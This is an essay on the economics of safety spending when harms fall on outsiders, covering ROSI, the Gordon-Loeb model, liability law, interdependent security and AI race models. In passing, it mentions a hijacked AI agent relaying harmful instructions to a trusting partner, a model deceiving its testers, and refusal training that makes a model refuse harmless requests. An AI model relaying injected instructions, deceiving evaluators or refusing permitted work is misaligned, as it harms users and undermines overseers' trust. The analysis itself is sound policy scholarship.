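# How firms decide safety spending when most of the loss falls on others

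## Which losses a firm counts when it chooses safety measures

A safety measure here means any use of a firm's money, computing power or time to lower the chance or size of a harm. A chemical plant fits pressure valves, a bank encrypts its customers' records, and a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) tests its models before release and trains them to refuse certain requests. No firm can take every possible measure, and a common way to choose among them is to ask how much each would save the firm. This works well enough for a fire in the firm's own warehouse, but badly when most of the damage falls on outsiders, because their losses do not appear in the firm's accounts. Economists call such losses externalities, and factory pollution is the textbook example.

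In AI, the problem concerns both developers, which train models, and deployers, which build models into their own products or operations, as a travel agency does when it puts a chatbot on its website. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2023, several of them have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Most such commitments are voluntary, so it is an open question whether they lead a developer to spend more on safety than its own losses would justify. Answering that question requires a clear idea of what the developer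 would have done anyway.

### How a firm ranks its measures

The firm begins by listing the incidents it fears. For each one it estimates the cost of a single occurrence and how many occurrences to expect in a year, and multiplies the two to get a yearly expected loss. It then estimates how far a given measure would shrink that loss and sets the reduction against the measure's yearly price. Security staff express the result as the return on security investment, or ROSI:

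ROSI = (yearly expected loss prevented − yearly cost of the measure) ÷ yearly cost of the measure

A measure with a return on security investment (ROSI) of zero just pays for itself. *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a company that suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, an expected loss of €75,000. Anti-virus software that stops 80% of the attacks prevents €60,000 of loss and costs €25,000, for a ROSI of 140%.

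The inputs are often little better than guesses. ENISA notes that one organisation might value the loss of a stolen laptop at €2,000, the price of the machine, while another might value it at €100,000 because it could lose contracts over the files on it. ENISA also reprints a passage by the security writer Bruce Schneier about a chlorine plant. Nobody knows whether a large and deadly explosion there would cost the company $100 million or $10 billion, or whether the yearly odds are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, so the formula can justify spending anything from $10 to $100,000 a year on prevention. Schneier was making a point about bad data, but his example also shows whose losses the formula counts. It uses the cost of the explosion to the company, which includes harm to people living downwind only to the extent that they could make the company pay for it.

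The formula is still in everyday use. Stogner and Voicu (2026), in *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction*, put its popularity down to its simplicity. They fault it for treating future money as equal to present money, for neglecting how quickly threats change, and for encouraging short-term thinking. The remedies they propose come from corporate finance, and these sharpen the estimate of the firm's own savings without widening it to anybody else's. They also remark that if a security project would return 8% and new product features 20%, the choice is obvious. A measure with a positive ROSI can thus still lose out to some other use of the money. (How much a firm should spend on safety in total is a harder problem, for which economists have separate models.)

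### One measure, two answers

The private loss is the part of the harm from an incident that the firm pays for, including through fines, damages and lost business. The external loss is the part that falls on other people or firms and that the firm does not pay for. The social loss is the sum of the two.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two proposals (the figures are invented). The first is a filter that makes it harder for criminals to use the developer's model for fraud. It would cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a large fraud from 4% to 1%. Such a fraud would cost the developer $20 million and other people $400 million. The second is a set of standby servers, which would cost $0.5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an outage from 10% to 5%. An outage would cost the developer $20 million and other people nothing.

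| | Fraud filter, private loss only | Fraud filter, social loss | Standby servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per incident | $20 million | $420 million | $20 million |
| Fall in yearly chance | 3 percentage points | 3 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Yearly loss prevented | $0.6 million | $12.6 million | $1 million |
| Yearly cost | $2 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| ROSI | −70% | +530% | +100% |

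A firm that ranks measures by its own ROSI buys the servers and rejects the filter. Its arithmetic is correct, and it may know how much a fraud would harm the victims. But the filter is a bad buy for the firm if it costs more than $0.6 million, while society gains from it at any price below $12.6 million. At any price between those figures, the firm won't buy the filter even though society would benefit.

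For the $2 million filter to break even, the firm's own loss from a fraud would have to be about $67 million instead of $20 million. Courts, customers or regulators would have to shift about $47 million of the outsiders' loss on to the firm, or "internalise" it, which is less than an eighth of the $400 million total. A firm's choices can therefore begin to change before it pays for all the harm it does, although it would have to bear a larger share for a more expensive measure.

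Counting only its own losses also affects how much risk a firm takes on in the first place. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a firm that chooses how widely to use capable AI when wider use exposes it to costlier security breaches. The external loss is a multiple, *e*, of the firm's private loss *L*, so with a breach probability *p* the expected social damage is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*. (In the fraud example, *e* is 20.) In the model, a firm that considers only *p* × *L* never deploys less AI than would be best for society, and may deploy more. A firm can therefore adopt every safeguard justified by its own expected losses and still do too much of the risky activity.

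### Harmed outsiders in the professional standards

The usual methods for measuring cyber risk exclude outsiders' losses by definition. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, an industry standard, measures risk from the standpoint of the "primary stakeholder", the party that bears the economic loss. It lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, the cost of responding, the cost of replacing assets, fines and court judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. Customers whose data a thief has taken are "secondary stakeholders", and the standard counts the losses their reaction causes the primary stakeholder, but not the harm they suffer themselves. If they sue or take their business elsewhere, it classes them as "secondary threat agents", which puts them in the same broad category as the thief.

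In the Open Group's example, criminals break into a payment processor and use the stolen data to commit credit fraud against consumers. The processor's recovery costs are its primary loss. When the consumers demand relief, the processor faces a secondary loss, which it may limit by paying for credit monitoring. The analyst multiplies the estimated chance that an incident will provoke such a reaction by what the reaction would cost the firm. The consumers' own losses affect the result only if they make consumers more likely to react or increase what they can claim. People do not react to an incident they have not noticed or cannot trace to the firm.

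This is reasonable in a tool for business managers, who need to know what their own company stands to lose, but it means that the ready-made figures a firm can put into the ROSI formula are private losses. The best-known figure comes from a yearly survey of breached organisations. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on the 602 organisations in the latest round. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a trade-press breakdown of the same survey, lists the cost categories as detection and escalation, lost sales, departing customers, reputational damage, legal fees, fines and notification. The time a customer spends undoing an identity theft is reflected in the average cost only if she leaves, sues or gets the company to compensate her.

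Guidance for AI covers a wider range of losses. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's AI risk framework, lists individuals, groups, society and the environment among those an AI system can harm, and notes that the people harmed are not always users. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. It leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance, even though, by NIST's own account, the risk that remains after all precautions falls directly on end users and affected communities.

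### Who bears the harm from AI

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies each by the living entity most directly harmed: a single person, a group such as employees or students, society at large, an organisation, or nature. For a firm's accounts, it is more useful to classify incidents by the injured party's dealings with the firm, because those dealings determine whether the firm ends up bearing any of the loss.

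Customers have the most influence over which losses a firm counts. A business that buys access to a model can bargain over the price, write terms into the contract or go to a competitor. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this influence with one developer and several competing deployers. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer suffers nothing directly, but the agency will pay a higher access fee for a safer model, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. In Tsoy's model, the developer may still invest too little, even judged only by the industry's own profits, because the fee does not return the full value of its safety work. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

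Users, the people who talk to the chatbot, can complain, leave or go to court, but only if they notice that something went wrong. Someone who loses a refund because of confident bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad, and then neither the developer nor the travel agency hears of it.

Bystanders have no contract or subscription to cancel when a product harms them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the price of the product does not reflect. If the case becomes known, bad publicity can make the company bear some of the loss. Otherwise the victim can go to court, but Bengio and colleagues regard the legal position as unsettled. Harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, companies keep much of their risk management private, and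 responsibility is spread over the developer, the application builder, the deployer and the user who typed the request.

Firms have the least reason to count losses that fall on society at large. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists misinformation that pollutes shared sources of knowledge, and harms spread thinly across hiring, lending, healthcare and education, which are hard to trace and therefore hard to price. A company can even profit from releasing a powerful model because people can put it to so many uses, including harmful ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers are unlikely to be liable under present law for harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because a court could seldom tell whose system caused them. The same paper raises the prospect of an accident bad enough to turn the public against AI companies in general, as the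 Three Mile Island reactor accident turned it against nuclear power. That loss would fall mostly on competitors of the company that caused the accident, and their losses are as external to that company's choice of safety measures as a bystander's.

Bengio and colleagues classify the problem as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety, they write, where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Each of these features keeps the company from bearing the loss, for a different reason. If a harm is diffuse, no single victim has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. A delayed harm arrives after the product has earned its money and perhaps after the managers responsible have moved on. If nobody can trace the harm, nobody knows which company to sue or boycott.

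Experts also think AI developers have less to lose than the public, though still a good deal. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. On a five-point scale of vulnerability, AI users and affected members of the public scored 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. Developers typically scored 3 to 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to their exposure to liability, reputational harm and regulatory action. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 to 5 for responsibility to act. These ratings can't be converted into the dollar ratio of external to private loss that the ROSI sums require, but they are a reason not to set the private loss at zero.

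### What would count as escaping

A developer with a frontier safety framework departs from this reasoning if the framework leads it to spend more on safety than it expects to save by reducing its own losses. In the example, that means buying the fraud filter despite a ROSI of −70%, giving up $1.4 million a year. Safety spending here includes the cost of delay and lost sales, since a developer that holds back a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

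A large safety budget is not enough to pass this test. A developer that expects a fraud scandal to cost it $100 million will buy the filter out of self-interest, because 3% of $100 million is $3 million and the filter costs $2 million. Estimates of private loss are also so imprecise, as Schneier's chlorine plant shows, that a firm or its critics can later explain almost any purchase as self-interest. The most informative cases are those where the cost is large and visible and the developer's own stake is plainly small, such as when it postpones a lucrative release over a danger that outsiders would bear and could hardly trace.

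Publishing a framework can also change how much a safety measure is worth to the firm. Suppose that going back on a public promise to install the filter would cost the developer an expected $1.4 million a year in lost customers, lawsuits and departing staff. The filter then pays for itself. The framework helps make people outside the firm safer by internalising part of the external loss, but this works only as long as outsiders can detect a broken promise and make the developer pay for it. Bengio and colleagues report that it is currently hard to tell how consistently companies apply their risk management practices, because there is little incident reporting or monitoring.

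A developer might have bought the filter even without a framework, because its founders cared about fraud or because a large customer insisted. Crediting the framework therefore requires a comparison, such as with the same developer's conduct before it adopted the framework, or with a decision in which managers wanted to release a model but held back because of the framework's terms.

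## Models of a single firm's safety spending

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is the best-known account of how much a firm should spend on safety in total. Gordon and Loeb modelled a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list or a website, and remark that the same reasoning could apply to other assets. Economists who study accident law use almost the same mathematics to work out how courts and taxes can make people more careful, so the two literatures can be read together.

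### The Gordon-Loeb model

A firm faces a possible breach that would cost it *L*. If it spends nothing beyond its existing protections, the chance of the breach is *v*, and its expected loss is *vL*. (Gordon and Loeb also multiply the loss by the chance that anybody attacks at all. The examples here assume that somebody will.) Extra spending of *z* lowers the chance of a breach to *S*(*z*). Each additional dollar helps, but by less than the one before, and no amount of money brings the chance to zero. One formula with these properties is

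*S*(*z*) = *v* ÷ (α*z* + 1)^β

where α and β measure how effective the spending is. Take *v* = 0.5, β = 1 and α = 1 per million dollars. The first $1 million then halves the chance of a breach, from 50% to 25%. Halving it again takes another $2 million, and a third halving takes $4 million more.

The firm gains (*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* from its spending and pays *z*. It should go on spending while another dollar saves more than a dollar of expected loss, and stop when the last dollar saves exactly one:

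−*S*′(*z*) × *L* = 1

Here *S*′(*z*) is the change in the chance of a breach per extra dollar. Solving this for the formula above gives the best level of spending:

*z*\* = [(*v*αβ*L*)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] ÷ α

With the example's values, that is the square root of *vL*, minus one, in millions of dollars. Suppose *L* is $20 million, the developer's own loss from a large fraud in the earlier example. The first dollar of spending saves the firm $10 of expected loss. After the firm has spent $2.16 million, the next dollar saves only $1, so it stops, leaving a 16% chance of a breach.

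If *L* is $2 million or less, the firm spends nothing, because even the first dollar would save it no more than a dollar. No minimum level of care is therefore worthwhile for every firm. A developer that expected a fraud to cost it $1.5 million would add no protection, however much the fraud harmed the victims.

Gordon and Loeb's second formula, *S*(*z*) = *v*^(α*z*+1), suits targets that become very expensive to protect when they are highly exposed. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the initial chance of a breach, *v*, is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to justify the expense. They mention a firm's plan to sell one of its business units, which could leak through so many people that protecting it isn't worth the cost. An AI developer convinced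 that determined users would get round almost any filter could stop paying for filters for the same reason.

### The 37% rule

For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending is always below 1/*e* (*e* ≈ 2.718), or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is often much lower. For the first formula, the upper limit is 25% when β = 1 and about 30% when β = 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows. The firm in the example spends $2.16 million, or 22% of its expected loss of $10 million.

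Gordon and Loeb left open whether the rule held for every formula that met their conditions. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that it holds whenever *S*, the remaining chance of a breach, is "log-convex". This means that each extra dollar cuts *S* by the same percentage as the previous dollar, or by a smaller one.

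Let *S*\* be the chance that remains at the best level of spending. The stopping condition implies that the last dollar cuts this chance at a proportional rate of 1/(*LS*\*). Earlier dollars cut it at the same proportional rate or faster, so the starting chance *v* must be at least *S*\* × *e*^*a*, where *a* = *z*\*/(*LS*\*). Therefore *z*\*/(*vL*) is at most *a* × *e*^(−*a*), which reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *a* = 1.

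The rule fails when each further dollar of spending removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) uses the formula *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* for threats that a firm can eliminate completely for a finite sum *b*. With *k* just above 2, the best level of spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss, and a small change to the formula gives the same result while meeting Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Relaxing one smoothness condition allows *k* to fall towards 1, and the figure then approaches 100%. When partial measures achieve little and a complete fix costs slightly less than the expected loss, the firm should buy the complete fix.

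An AI developer can remove certain risks outright by leaving a capability out of a product or by not releasing a model. Rejecting such a step merely because it costs more than 37% of the expected loss would be a mistake.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that safety has no fixed costs, so a firm can buy as little as it likes. In the example, spending $2.16 million leaves the firm $4.7 million better off. If it first had to pay more than $4.7 million to set up a testing team, it would spend nothing on safety. If the firm counted a social loss of $420 million, the team would be worth setting up at any price below $182 million.

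### Adding the losses of outsiders

In the original model, *L* is the firm's private loss. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model in 2015 by adding the external loss to *L*, which makes it the social loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the model for practitioners, presents both versions. Farrow's *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* gives an example of an external loss that falls on other firms, in which banks must reissue payment cards after another company's breach.

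Counting outsiders' losses leaves the mathematics the same, so the ceiling on spending becomes 37% of the expected social loss. The ceiling therefore rises by 37% of the expected external loss. Gordon and his colleagues describe this as the most by which the socially best investment can increase, but the investment can rise by more than the ceiling does. In one case, a firm with a private loss of $2 million spends nothing. Adding an external loss of $2 million raises the best level of spending to $0.41 million, which is 41% of the added expected loss of $1 million.

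The bound is very loose when the external loss is large. With a social loss of $420 million, the best level of spending in the example is $13.5 million, but the firm chooses to spend $2.16 million. The extra $11.3 million is less than 6% of the expected external loss of $200 million, and it would cut the remaining chance of a breach from 16% to 3.5%. At the firm's chosen level, another dollar of spending would reduce the total expected loss by $21, of which $1 is the firm's own.

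The table shows what happens as the firm counts more of the $420 million. The last column is the firm's spending plus everyone's remaining expected loss, so lower is better.

| Loss the firm counts | Safety spending | Remaining chance of a breach | Spending plus expected social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million or less | $0 | 50% | $210 million |
| $20 million | $2.16 million | 16% | $68.6 million |
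| $100 million | $6.1 million | 7.1% | $35.8 million |
| $220 million | $9.5 million | 4.8% | $29.5 million |
| $420 million | $13.5 million | 3.5% | $28.0 million |

Shifting half of the external loss on to the firm (from the second row to the fourth) achieves 96% of the possible improvement, because the first dollars spent on safety bring most of the benefit. The result would not hold for an all-or-nothing measure such as the earlier fraud filter, which the firm buys only once its share of the loss justifies the full price.

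### Making the firm pay

A government can close the gap with a Pigouvian charge, a tax equal to the expected harm an activity does to others. In the example, the charge would be $400 million times the remaining chance of a breach. A firm that spent nothing on safety would owe $200 million, one that spent $2.16 million would owe $63 million, and one that spent $13.5 million would owe $13.8 million. With the charge added to its other costs, the firm minimises the same total as society and chooses to spend $13.5 million. A flat fee would not have this effect, because the firm would owe the same amount however careful it was.

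To set the charge, the government must know how likely a breach is at each level of spending. Courts need less information because they act after the harm has happened. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, compares the two main rules courts use. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than "due care", a standard the court sets.

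Strict liability and negligence can both produce the best level of spending. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay the whole $420 million if a breach occurs, so it spends $13.5 million. Under negligence, if the court sets due care at $13.5 million, a firm that meets the standard bears that cost plus its own expected loss of $0.7 million, or $14.2 million in all. The firm complies because if it fell short, it would also have to compensate the victims, and its total cost would be at least $28 million.

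Under strict liability, a court has to measure only the harm, but under negligence it also has to work out the best level of care and how much care the firm took. Courts can't easily observe some kinds of care, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror (Shavell's example) or, perhaps, how hard a developer's staff tried to break a model before its release. Strict liability gives a firm a reason to take precautions that a court can't see, and negligence doesn't. But a firm that is unsure how much care a court will expect under negligence may spend more than due care requires, to avoid being found liable.

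Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the rules also differ in how much risky activity they permit. Suppose an AI product creates $20 million in benefits, all of which the firm collects as income. Even with the best level of safety spending, the product costs society $28 million, so the firm should not offer it. Strict liability makes the firm bear the full $28 million, so it withdraws the product. Under negligence, the firm pays only $14.2 million and makes a profit, while outsiders bear an expected loss of $13.8 million.

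Liability is less necessary when the victims are customers who can judge the risk. Shavell shows that if customers know how dangerous each firm's product is, they will pay less for the riskier ones, and firms will take the best level of care without the threat of a lawsuit. If customers know only the average danger across an industry, no firm can charge extra for being safer, and without liability none will take care. Prices don't protect bystanders in either case.

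Liability gives a firm the full incentive to spend on safety only if victims can identify who harmed them. If they can trace a fraud to the developer's model in only a quarter of cases, expected damages fall from $400 million to $100 million. The firm, which also stands to lose $20 million of its own, then spends $6.7 million on safety. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages in the cases that succeed, here by a factor of four. The firm would then owe victims $1.6 billion in each of those cases, which it might not be able to pay.

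### When the firm cannot pay

A person with only $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court orders them to pay $30,000 or $100,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled such people and firms, which lawyers call judgment-proof. In his example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets is considering a nuclear power station. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

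Strict liability makes the firm in the running example liable for the whole loss, but if it has only $100 million to lose, it acts as if *L* were $100 million. It then spends $6.1 million on safety, less than half the best level. Raising the damages would not change its behaviour.

A negligence rule can induce more safety spending than strict liability because a firm that meets the standard owes victims nothing. In the example, meeting the standard costs $13.5 million, and any firm with more than about $115 million to lose finds that cheaper than risking a lawsuit. Under strict liability, a firm would spend that much only if it had at least $420 million to lose. But a firm with $100 million to lose would ignore the negligence standard and spend $6.1 million, the same as under strict liability.

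Shavell's ranking of the two rules depends on treating care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that the ranking reverses when a firm pays for care in cash, with strict liability producing more care than negligence. The form of payment matters partly because victims cannot claim money the firm has already spent on safety, which makes care slightly cheaper for the firm. In the example, this effect raises spending only from $6.07 million to $6.11 million, because the safety budget is small next to the firm's wealth. It would matter more for a start-up that spent a large part of its capital on safety.

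Shavell discusses compulsory insurance as one of several remedies. If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly, the premium works like a Pigouvian charge and the firm takes the best level of care. If the insurer can't, insurance makes matters worse. A power company worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy may not pay for extra inspections or better training that it might have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk. Few firms would insure voluntarily, since much of the premium would cover losses that they could otherwise leave to the victims. In the model, a firm that cares only about average outcomes never buys insurance voluntarily.

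A government could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would also exclude small firms whose activities are worth the risk. It could make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, which helps if the parent has money and some control over what the subsidiary does. Direct safety regulation does not depend on the firm's wealth, but the regulator must know which precautions are worth taking. A firm that follows the rules can also still engage in too much of the regulated activity.

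### How well the assumptions fit AI

Like ROSI, the model depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate. Gordon and Loeb concede this even for ordinary computer security, and AI developers have an even shorter record to work from. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2010) found little evidence for any particular formula. The main study he discusses, of Japanese firms and e-mail viruses, compared only Gordon and Loeb's two formulas with each other.

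The amounts depend heavily on how effective safety spending is, which is uncertain. If it is a tenth as effective as in the example (α = 0.1), the firm spends nothing, while the best level for society is $35.8 million. If it is ten times as effective, the firm spends $0.9 million and the best level is $4.5 million. But whatever the value of α, as long as extra spending reduces risk with diminishing returns, a firm that counts only part of the loss never spends more than is best for society, and it spends less whenever some spending is worthwhile for society. The model is therefore better evidence that firms underspend than of how much they should spend.

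Gordon and Loeb consider a single threat in a single period, but AI systems face repeated attempts at misuse, and a trick that defeats one AI system's safeguards can spread quickly among users. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to attacks that arrive in bursts. Each attack raises the chance of another soon afterwards, and the firm's defences lose value over time. With the settings used for one simulation, these further attacks raise the rate from a background level of 27 per period to a long-run average of 67.5. Callegaro and colleagues found that a firm did significantly better if it adjusted its spending as attacks arrived than if it fixed a budget in advance. Adjusting spending in this way is useful for frauds and other frequent harms, where early incidents give a warning,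 but it offers little help with an accident so serious that the first occurrence causes most of the damage.

*Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model over several periods and shows that the prospect of a new technology can lower the best level of current security spending. A developer might put off building safeguards for an AI model that it expects to replace within months. Such a delay is sensible if the harm would end when the old model is withdrawn, but not if it would continue afterwards.

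Gordon and Loeb also assume that firms are risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. A risk-averse firm would spend more, and Farrow suggests allowing for risk aversion when a loss could be large. Risk aversion narrows the gap between private and social spending, but only by making the firm spend more to avoid its own losses. If a firm has $100 million to lose, it has no more financial reason to prevent an accident that costs outsiders $100 billion than one that costs them $1 billion, however cautious its managers are.

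The model is also harder to apply to AI because safety is often part of the product. Gordon and Loeb treat security as something a firm adds, although they mention that a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground would be perfectly secure but useless. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may make it refuse harmless ones too, and drive customers away. If each dollar of safety spending also cost the firm a dollar of lost profit, its spending in the example would fall from $2.16 million to $1.24 million, and it would spend nothing unless its private loss exceeded $4 million. If customers instead valued the extra reliability enough that the firm recovered fifty cents of every dollar it spent on safety, it would spend $3.5 million. A developer therefore has more reason to fix errors that annoy its customers than to prevent misuse that harms only strangers, even when both would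 cost it the same amount in lawsuits.

The assumption that losses are moderate fits worst. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes from their model, partly because risk neutrality is unrealistic when losses are that large. Some of the harms people fear from AI would exceed the value of any company, so even the largest developer would be judgment-proof. The formula in the example roughly illustrates the effect. With β = 1, if a firm can lose only a hundredth of the social loss and spends anything on safety, it leaves the chance of disaster ten times as high as it should be.

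A tax on the risk itself can correct this because the firm pays it before any harm happens, whereas liability takes effect only afterwards, when the firm's money has run out. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. The firm could pay for only a tenth of the damage, but it could afford a tax of $10,000, which equals the expected harm. To tax the risk of an AI catastrophe, the government would have to estimate the probability itself, and a tenfold error in that estimate would make the tax ten times too high or too low.

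## Models of competing and connected firms

In the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm's risk depends only on its own spending. Real firms share software, suppliers and customers, so carelessness at one can cause an accident at another. They also compete, and a firm that pauses to test its product may lose the market to one that doesn't. Either problem can stop firms from taking safety measures that would make them all better off.

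### When one firm's accident harms another

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with an airline that screens the bags its own passengers check in but is still exposed to bags transferred from other airlines. The bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. Two companies whose AI agents exchange messages could face a similar problem. Each can filter input from the public, but a hijacked agent at one company may pass harmful instructions to the other, which trusts its partner.

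The model has two identical firms. An unprotected firm has a chance *p* of causing itself a loss of *L*, and a chance *q* of passing the same loss on to its partner. Protection removes the first risk but not the risk of harm from the partner. A firm can lose *L* only once. Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.2, *L* is 100 and protection costs 18. The table shows a firm's expected cost, including the price of protection.

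| | Partner invests | Partner does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm invests | 18 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| Firm does not invest | 20 | 20 + 16 = 36 |

If the partner invests, protection saves the firm *pL* = 20, which is more than it costs. If the partner does not, there is a 20% chance that the partner will cause the loss anyway, so protection saves only *pL*(1 − *q*) = 16, which is less than it costs. Both firms investing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is neither investing, because a firm that changed course alone would be worse off. But each firm bears a cost of 18 if both invest and 36 if neither does.

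If protection costs less than 16, each firm buys it whatever the other does. Between 20 and 36, neither buys it, although both would gain if both did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to invest is unreliable because each firm profits by breaking it. Between 16 and 20, each firm will invest if it is assured that the other will. At a price of 18, a fine of slightly more than 2 on unprotected firms would provide that assurance, and no firm would have to pay it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could provide the same assurance by having its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen them.

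One firm's investment can also lead the others to invest. If one of the two could protect itself for 15, it would invest whatever its partner did, and the partner would then find it worth paying 18 for protection. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) worked out when this kind of tipping happens among firms that differ. In a later paper, *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, they identified the smallest group of firms whose investment would tip all the rest, and showed that it is also the cheapest group to persuade.

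Liability leads firms to invest at higher prices. A firm that had to compensate its partner for harm it passed on would invest at any price below 36, even if the partner did not invest. But liability requires establishing where the harm came from, which took months of forensic work in the Lockerbie case.

The number of firms matters most when the harm can be copied. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, whereas a bomb explodes only once, so each airline is less likely to receive it when there are more airlines. With the same *p*, *q* and *L*, protecting one machine when all the others are unprotected saves 16 on a network of two, 8.2 on a network of five and 2.7 on a network of ten. For airlines, the saving stays at about 16 regardless of how many there are. AI agents that pass messages to one another resemble the computer network, because a malicious instruction can be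 copied as easily as a virus.

All these sums include only the firms' own losses. Kunreuther and Heal note that harm to people outside the group is another reason for regulation, and even firms that coordinated perfectly would ignore that harm.

### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

Protection by one airline makes protection more worthwhile for the next. Vaccination can have the opposite effect, because a person surrounded by vaccinated people has little left to fear. Whether firms encourage each other or free-ride depends on how their separate efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases:

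- **Total effort:** safety depends on the sum of what everyone does. If several developers use the same free software library, the number of security flaws left in it depends on how much searching they all do.
- **Weakest link:** safety depends on whoever does least. A fraudster who can try several AI models will use the one that refuses least often.
- **Best shot:** safety depends on whoever does most. If one developer invents a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, and publishes it, every developer has it.

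Suppose, in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, that a shared incident has a 50% chance of happening and would cost one firm $20 million and another $2 million. Acting alone, the first firm would spend $2.16 million on prevention and the second nothing. Under total effort or best shot, they spend the same amounts and the chance falls to 16%. In the weakest-link case, the first firm's spending would have no effect because the second spends nothing, so neither firm spends anything and the chance stays at 50%.

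Varian also asks what happens as more firms join. If ten identical firms each stand to lose $20 million and safety depends on total effort, they still spend $2.16 million between them, although $9 million would be best for the group. In the weakest-link case, each of the ten will spend the right amount as long as it expects the others to match it. But when firms differ in how costly they find safety, each newcomer to a weakest-link system may be the most careless yet, so protection against fraud could get worse with every new developer, even if the existing ones changed nothing.

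The total-effort and weakest-link cases also need different legal rules. Varian finds that under total effort, fining only the firm that can reduce the risk most cheaply is enough. In the weakest-link case every firm has to act, and strict liability does not generally achieve this. A negligence rule can, because each firm knows from the standard of care what to expect of the others.

Many systems mix the three. For example, the most permissive AI model is of limited use to a criminal if it is too weak for the job, so the developer of the most capable model can still prevent harm that its rivals' models are too weak to enable.

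### Racing to be first

Competition also rewards speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Among companies, *e* can stand for the advantage of being first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, points out that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if that advantage is small.

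Suppose everybody knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2, and its expected payoff equals the level it chooses. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to 0.2 ÷ *e* before overtaking becomes worthwhile for the runner-up. When losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With *e* = 0.5 the chance is 60%, and with *e* at 0.2 or less the leader takes every precaution.

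Adding teams makes the race closer. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and *e* = 1, the winner's average safety level is 33% with two teams and 17% with five. The danger also grows when skill matters less than risk-taking, because a small cut in safety is then enough to overtake a rival.

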